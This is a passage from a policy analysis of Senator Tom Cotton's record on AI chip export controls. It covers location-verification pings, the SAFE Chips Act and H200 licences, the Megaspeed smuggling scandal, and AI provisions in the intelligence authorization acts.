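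Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that pings give little visibility between export and installation, because a chip in a crate cannot respond. A smuggler can also keep a chip disconnected once it reaches China, so the usual sign of smuggling would be a chip that fails to respond. This can also happen for innocent reasons, since some data centres have no internet connection for security reasons and large cloud companies don't run all their chips at once. A single unresponsive chip is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, but if 5,000 chips sold to the same new customer in Malaysia failed to respond, BIS would have an obvious place to look. To notice this, BIS needs a list of the chips that should be responding, so most proposals pair pings with a register.

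### Inspections and company attestations

The House versions of the bill would also accept audits or a company's own certification. An inspector who visits a site can count chips that are switched off, which a ping can't detect. But visits are expensive, and the Super Micro indictment describes one that allegedly went wrong. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the defendants had already shipped the real servers to China and filled the site with non-working replicas carrying copied labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. An inspector would have had a much better chance of noticing the replicas by asking to see a machine running than by only reading the labels.

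Video inspections are cheaper than in-person ones but easier to fake, and documents are easier still to forge. A cleverer option is to ask a customer to send a particular chip to the nearest American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that had been smuggled to Shenzhen would probably not arrive in time. Data centres already replace a few failed chips every year, so a small number of requests should cause little disruption, though embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

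The reliability of a company's attestation depends on who signs it. An American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia knows where its chips are and has a lot to lose by lying about them. A reseller founded last year may have nothing to lose, in which case its attestation would provide little assurance. This is presumably why the July 2025 House draft would accept certifications only from American companies.

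Avellar and Grunewald would combine constant pings, occasional video checks, and site visits where the risk is high or something odd has turned up. This seems right and suits an agency as small as BIS.

### Cost, feasibility and security

The equipment is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. In 2024 IAPS had estimated much less, under $1 million for the whole system over several years. Even so, the highest annual figure is about an eightieth of the $1 billion of chips that the *Financial Times* found had been smuggled to China in three months of 2025. The staff needed to follow up failed checks would probably cost more than the equipment, and these estimates don't include them.

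Chipmakers object more to the principle of a mandate. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), published three weeks before the House committee's vote, opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. A worldwide system is untested, since engineers have demonstrated the method only on a small scale, using Nvidia's H100 chips, but it would remain untested as long as nobody had to deploy it. The association's members had asked in July 2025 for a full technical review before any legislation, and that review could include small trials without delaying the whole idea.

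The objection that locating chips is "potentially infeasible" is harder to defend, partly because of Nvidia's own statements and products. In May 2025 the company acknowledged that it could develop a way for chips to transmit limited data, including their location. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the location feature uses the delay in messages to Nvidia's servers, which is the principle behind the pings in the bill.

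Nvidia's software can locate chips whose owners cooperate, but customers choose whether to use it, and a smuggler would not. To cover uncooperative owners, as the bill must, an exporter would have to make the location check a condition of sale and act when a customer stopped responding.

In November 2026 Bill Foster, the House bill's co-lead, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately called the measures feasible. When technical safeguards came up, he said, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He said Nvidia "never put anything in writing", and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster wants the bill to pass, so he has a reason to present the conversation favourably. But he is a former physicist who has designed chips, and what he describes is consistent with Nvidia's own product.

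The time needed to comply is a stronger objection than feasibility. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, far longer than the six months in Cotton's original bill. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, expects a software update to be much less work. Because the House texts allow a year or more and do not require new hardware, this objection is now much weaker.

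Security critics worry that attackers could exploit a location system. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the bill, points out that American agencies, hospitals and utilities would use the same chips as foreign buyers. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could learn where sensitive machines are, or perhaps disrupt them. The group compares the bill with the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device from the National Security Agency with a built-in way for the government to read messages. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in that access system, and the device was never widely adopted.

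The comparison to Clipper is weaker for pings than for kill switches. Clipper gave the government access to the contents of conversations, whereas a ping reveals only a chip's rough location. Nvidia blurred the same distinction in summer 2025 when it answered questions about its chips by arguing against backdoors and kill switches, neither of which a ping requires. Pings still add some risk. Data-centre firewalls normally block outside pings, so owners would have to open a channel to the landmark servers, and programmers make mistakes even in simple software. Engineers can limit the damage by keeping the location software separate from everything else on the machine, but they can't eliminate the risk.

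Foster's proposals also give opponents reason to fear that a location system would make stricter requirements easier to impose later. He told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, and in November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill requiring a valid licence before an advanced chip could connect. That would be much closer to a kill switch than anything in the Chip Security Act, whose House versions specify that they do not require one.

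The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the requirement, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. But it calls them a cheap deterrent, especially for big data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This is the supporters' best argument, because faking locations may work for 20 chips but fail for 20,000, and the large shipments matter most. Six companies that track sensitive shipments also endorsed the bill in June 2026, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, but they might well sell more services if it passed.

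### Whether foreign buyers would accept it

China gave an early sign of how a hostile government might use the issue. In July 2025, weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. According to CSIS, the regulators cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users' locations or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. Transformer suggests that the tracking legislation had fuelled Beijing's concerns, although Congress had not passed it and it placed no requirements on the H20.

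China later restricted H20 imports, but its conduct since then suggests that fear of tracking was not the only reason. In January 2026 it allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner, as it tried to balance its need for computing power against support for Chinese chipmakers. A government convinced that Nvidia's chips were being used to spy on it would have been unlikely to approve a more powerful one six months later. The summons may have been partly meant to push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers.

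Buyers elsewhere matter more to the bill because their chips are the ones it would track. CSIS compares their position with that of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because of concerns that the United States could control it through its software. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look like a tool of the US government. A customer might well trust a feature it can switch off but distrust the same feature when American law requires it.

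The Atlantic Council's idea of "trusted trade" assumes the opposite. Both sides are guessing, because no country has yet been subject to the requirement. For now, buyers have few good alternatives. A former US official quoted in FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) said the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. Given that gap, most customers would probably object to the requirement but still buy the American chip. If Huawei catches up, a tracking requirement could start to cost American chipmakers significant sales.

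### Three cases

Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 5,000 Nvidia chips and ships them to Shenzhen. If the chips stay connected, a server in Singapore will wait at least 26 ms for each reply, too long to confirm that they are somewhere permitted. If the company disconnects them, all 5,000 will stop replying. Either way, the exporter has something to investigate. This is the only one of the three cases that location verification can catch, and whether BIS learns of it depends on which version of the reporting rule Congress passes.

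A Chinese company could also rent the chips over the internet while they stay in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so a reply could reach Singapore in little more than 3 ms, and the chips would correctly pass the location check. Whether the rental is legal depends on who the customer is and what it is doing, which a ping doesn't measure. Someone would have to examine the cloud company's customers to catch an illegal rental. CSIS would require cloud companies to verify their clients much as banks do, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power each client receives.

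Finally, suppose the Commerce Department licenses a sale of the same chips to a company in Shenzhen. A location check could confirm that they had arrived and perhaps show whether they later moved to another city. It could not show whether the buyer had let the Chinese military use them, and it would not flag their presence in China, since the licence allows it. To keep those chips out of China, Cotton would have to stop the department from granting the licence.

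## Cotton's work as Intelligence chairman on chip sales, smuggling and AI

Cotton has backed a bill to stop the Commerce Department from granting such licences. But he has said very little in public about the administration's decisions to grant them, and has directed most of his criticism at smuggling.

### Trump's decisions on the H20 and Blackwell

Commerce restricted the H20 in April 2025 because officials feared the chip would power Chinese supercomputers. The July reversal was part of an agreement reached in trade talks with Beijing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025). Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, was among the former officials who publicly asked the president to restore the restriction. Cotton warned American chip firms in May against sending advanced chips to China,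 but he appears to have made no public statement about the H20 reversal.

Most Republican critics of China were just as cautious. By September they had largely stopped short of challenging Trump over his chip deals, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025), and Democrats who wanted Jensen Huang to testify about the H20 found no Republican support. John Moolenaar was an exception and openly opposed lifting the ban.

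Cotton spoke up much more readily when he agreed with the president. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in autumn 2025, many in Congress worried that Trump would let China buy a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced chip at the time. Trump left the restrictions in place. In early November, Cotton and seven other Republican senators wrote to applaud his "foresight and wisdom", Nellis reported for Reuters. Cotton also co-sponsored a resolution by Democrat Chris Coons of Delaware on restricting access to the chips needed for the most capable AI models, according to Roll Call.

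### The SAFE Chips Act and the H200

On 4 December 2025 Cotton went further by becoming an original co-sponsor of the SAFE Chips Act, led by Coons and the Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would make Commerce require a licence for advanced chips going to China and other "foreign adversary" countries, and refuse every application. The ban would also apply to Chinese companies abroad, so a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm could not buy the chips. It would not stop that firm from renting chips owned by others.

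The bill measures a chip mainly by its "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more would fall under the ban. The limit is lower for chips that pack their computing power into a small area, and the bill sets separate limits on how fast a chip can move data. The H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 296 × 8 = 2,368. The limit at its density would be 2,400, so the bill would not have affected H20 sales. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the highest limit.

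These limits would have stayed fixed for 30 months. After that, Commerce could have changed them if it briefed Congress 30 days ahead and a majority of an interagency committee approved.

Cotton presented the bill as support for Trump, saying in *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025) that it would "codify current administration policy". A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post described it as a way to block the administration from loosening its rules. Both descriptions were accurate at the time, because writing current policy into law would also stop the president from changing it.

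Four days later, on 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. Trump put the payment at 25 percent. The new policy contradicted the bill that Cotton had just described as administration policy.

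Democrats objected immediately in *Reed & Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump’s U-Turn on AI Chip Sales*, from Senator Jack Reed's office. Cotton again appears to have said nothing publicly. He may have objected in private, and his name on the SAFE Chips Act left little doubt about his position. But other Republicans were willing to object publicly. In January 2026, David Sacks attacked a bill to restrict chip sales that Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was promoting. Mast replied that Sacks was free to recommend H200 sales to the president, but that he himself advised against them, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. His committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2.

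### What Commerce approved

Mast's committee released Commerce Department records showing the size of the licensed trade on 19 November 2026. By 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. Tencent and its subsidiaries could receive 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Both are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, and more than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies on that list. The Defense Department added some of these buyers only after Commerce had approved their licences.

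EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records cover licences from December 2025 onwards and are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee in April 2026 that no H200s had gone to China. This could be true even though his department had been approving licences for months, because approval did not necessarily mean the chips had shipped. Coons pressed him for a clearer answer on both licences and shipments, according to Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026).

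Still, the number of approved chips is large compared with the number smuggled. Epoch AI's middle estimate was that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. An H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100, with more and faster memory. If most of the approved chips were H200s and all of them arrived, about six months of licences would have supplied more computing power than years of smuggling. The mix of models and the number delivered are uncertain, so the real figure could be much lower. But if Cotton wants to deny China computing power, licences deserve at least as much of his attention as smuggling.

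In a letter to Lutnick of 29 July 2026, Cotton asked for "strict export controls on advanced compute" and commended "the administration's current efforts". He did not mention the H200, although the policy on it was more than seven months old by then. The licence figures were not yet public.

### The letters on smuggling

Cotton was far more direct about diversion. On 13 October 2025, four days after a *New York Times* investigation of Megaspeed, Cotton (2025) asked Lutnick to investigate the company. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud business that began as part of 7Road, which Cotton described as owned by the Chinese government. The letter repeated several details from the newspaper:

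- Megaspeed had accounted for nearly 2 percent of one American company's worldwide data-centre sales the year before. The company was evidently Nvidia, which the letter names a few lines later.
- The chips had travelled through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under American sanctions.
- Megaspeed's offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty, and its executives mostly lived in China.
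- US officials had found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

Cotton wanted the Commerce Department to look into Megaspeed's ownership and any ties it had to American chip companies. He presented his request as supporting the president, writing that smuggling "undermines the President".

On 30 October Cotton (2025) proposed Malaysia as a place to test new ways of preventing diversion. Washington would help Malaysian officials find out who really owned new data-centre companies, so that they could spot Chinese involvement. "Willing" chip companies would add software or firmware checks to chips bound for Malaysia, and in return those shipments would clear customs faster. The plan needed no new law, and a trial would also have answered some of the industry's complaints that nobody had tested location checks on a large scale. However, the companies most worth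 checking would be the least likely to volunteer.

By March 2026 Cotton wanted technical anti-diversion measures to be mandatory. On 20 March, just after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment, he and Bill Huizenga asked Lutnick to start requiring them without waiting for Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. Their letter, released by Cotton's office, lists several cases. In one, smugglers used front buyers and stripped Nvidia's labels off the chips. In another, Singapore officials raided more than 20 sites and charged three people over false paperwork. The letter also cites an American official's claim that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which the United States had never allowed China to buy.

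To support their case, Cotton and Huizenga quoted Jeffrey Kessler, Lutnick's under secretary in charge of BIS, who had said that the smuggling his office caught might be "just the tip of the iceberg". The Commerce Department already accepted that smuggling was serious, so the dispute was about what it would do about it.

### Cotton's break with Lutnick

Megaspeed became a national scandal in November 2026, after Jensen Huang admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. The two are not related, and he denies giving her confidential information. When Trump pushed for Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, Cotton said the affair was "not resolved because Jensen Huang has his job back", according to Political Wire's *Tom Cotton Says ‘Congress Has Much to Investigate’* (2026). Cotton also said in the statement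 that he had warned the administration "from the start" about "both smuggling and remote access". He did not mention the licensed sales. His October and March letters concern smuggling and do not ask for rules on remote access.

Cotton's main charge, made in an interview that *The Wall Street Journal* published on 20 November, was that Lutnick and his deputies had spent more than a year ignoring letters and warnings about companies suspected of diverting chips. *Top Republican Senator Says Lutnick Ignored His Warnings on AI Chips* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that if Lutnick wanted his support, "perhaps he should have responded to my many letters". He also said Commerce had declined to blacklist Megaspeed and had held off tightening export restrictions, partly to avoid complicating trade talks with Beijing.

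Asked about the interview the same day, Trump said he still had confidence in Lutnick. Cotton did not call for Lutnick to leave office, but he advised Trump that if he lost confidence in him, he should nominate a successor quickly, while Republicans still controlled the Senate.

On 3 December, Cotton told CNBC that he would follow the inquiry into Nvidia's chips wherever it led, even into the Trump administration, as Raw Story's *'Wow'* (2026) reported. Three days later he said that "something went badly wrong inside the Department of Commerce", but that he did not want to jump to conclusions. He asked why "nothing really" happened until the scandal broke, according to Political Wire's *Tom Cotton Warns Commerce Chief Howard Lutnick* (2026).

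### How well the charge holds up

The government has taken some action on Megaspeed, so "nothing" is too strong. In a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments gave their own history of the case. Commerce began examining Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring raised concerns, and Justice now leads the criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang during 2025. Singapore's police found no offence, but they barred her from returning.

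*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June. In his October letter, Cotton also wrote that Megaspeed had stopped ordering from Nvidia, but he attributed this to the crackdown by Malaysia and Singapore.

His own letters are more consistent with the government's timeline than his later complaint is. In the October letter, he mentioned American officials inspecting a data centre, and in the March letter he wrote that Megaspeed "is now under investigation" over possible export violations. He therefore knew months before the scandal that someone was looking into the company.

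The evidence better supports a narrower charge, that Commerce opened an inquiry and then failed to press it. Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026) describes a *New York Times* report that the department halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. Unnamed officials told the newspaper that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited Kessler's permission. Justice later asked for the case and took it over. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

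Besides Cotton, White House and intelligence officials were also pressing Lutnick. They had urged him to act against Megaspeed since autumn 2025, sources told Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*. Marco Rubio, by then secretary of state and national security adviser, had drafted a memo on the company, and one source said Lutnick received it personally. At a meeting two days after the midterm elections, Scott Bessent asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. Lutnick said he would look into it. The sources said he had resisted for fear of escalating the trade war, which is close to what Cotton alleged.

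A listing would still have been useful because the Entity List would have restricted other suppliers too, while Nvidia's block bound only Nvidia. BIS could also have sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed. If officials suspected Megaspeed from 2024 and never formally warned its main supplier, Nvidia looks less culpable and the department looks worse. There may be an innocent explanation for the lack of a listing, since a public listing can alert suspects in a criminal inquiry, but the sources who spoke to Curi and Caputo gave trade as the reason.

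Cotton's narrower charge is therefore plausible, but it rests heavily on anonymous sources, some of whom may be rivals of Lutnick. According to VoteWiser's *Tom Cotton says Howard Lutnick must answer questions on Nvidia probe*, CBS News reported that dozens of other inquiries into suspected Nvidia transfers had stalled, and Lutnick's spokesman called allegations that Lutnick interfered "completely false". Todd Blanche has said that investigators have no evidence so far of wrongdoing by Nvidia. Nobody has established wrongdoing by any official, and no charges in the Megaspeed case were public as of 1 December.

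Cotton's more basic claim, that chips are being diverted to China, has gained support. Huang gave House investigators an 11-hour interview on 1 December. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China by diversion, which he had previously denied.

Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December before the Senate Banking Committee, on which Cotton does not sit. Its chairman, Tim Scott, has already ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro. Cotton's Intelligence Committee is better placed to find out what the intelligence agencies told Lutnick and when, but Cotton has only a few weeks left as its chairman.

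### AI in the intelligence acts

Cotton has more direct influence through the Intelligence Authorization Act, because his committee drafts the Senate's version. The act for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025 as part of that year's defence act. One provision required the intelligence agencies to keep DeepSeek off their systems. Another required the National Security Agency to produce guidance on protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage by foreign states. A third dealt with the agencies' own use of AI and encouraged them to reuse one another's systems where possible.

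The provision on theft addresses a gap in chip controls. A trained model is a file, and a thief who copies it does not need the chips used to train it. Running the model for many users still takes chips, so export controls would keep some of their value. But guidance does not oblige AI companies to improve their security.

The DeepSeek ban is firmer but covers only one developer and one part of the government. Cotton proposed a much wider ban in a July 2026 letter released by his office. He noted that the Pentagon already barred its contractors from using DeepSeek, but that Microsoft, a major federal supplier, was considering it for one of its Copilot products. He also argued that Chinese developers could hide backdoors in models that anyone can download, and that audits offer only limited assurance against them. Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*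 reports that Commerce did not comment on the letter when asked.
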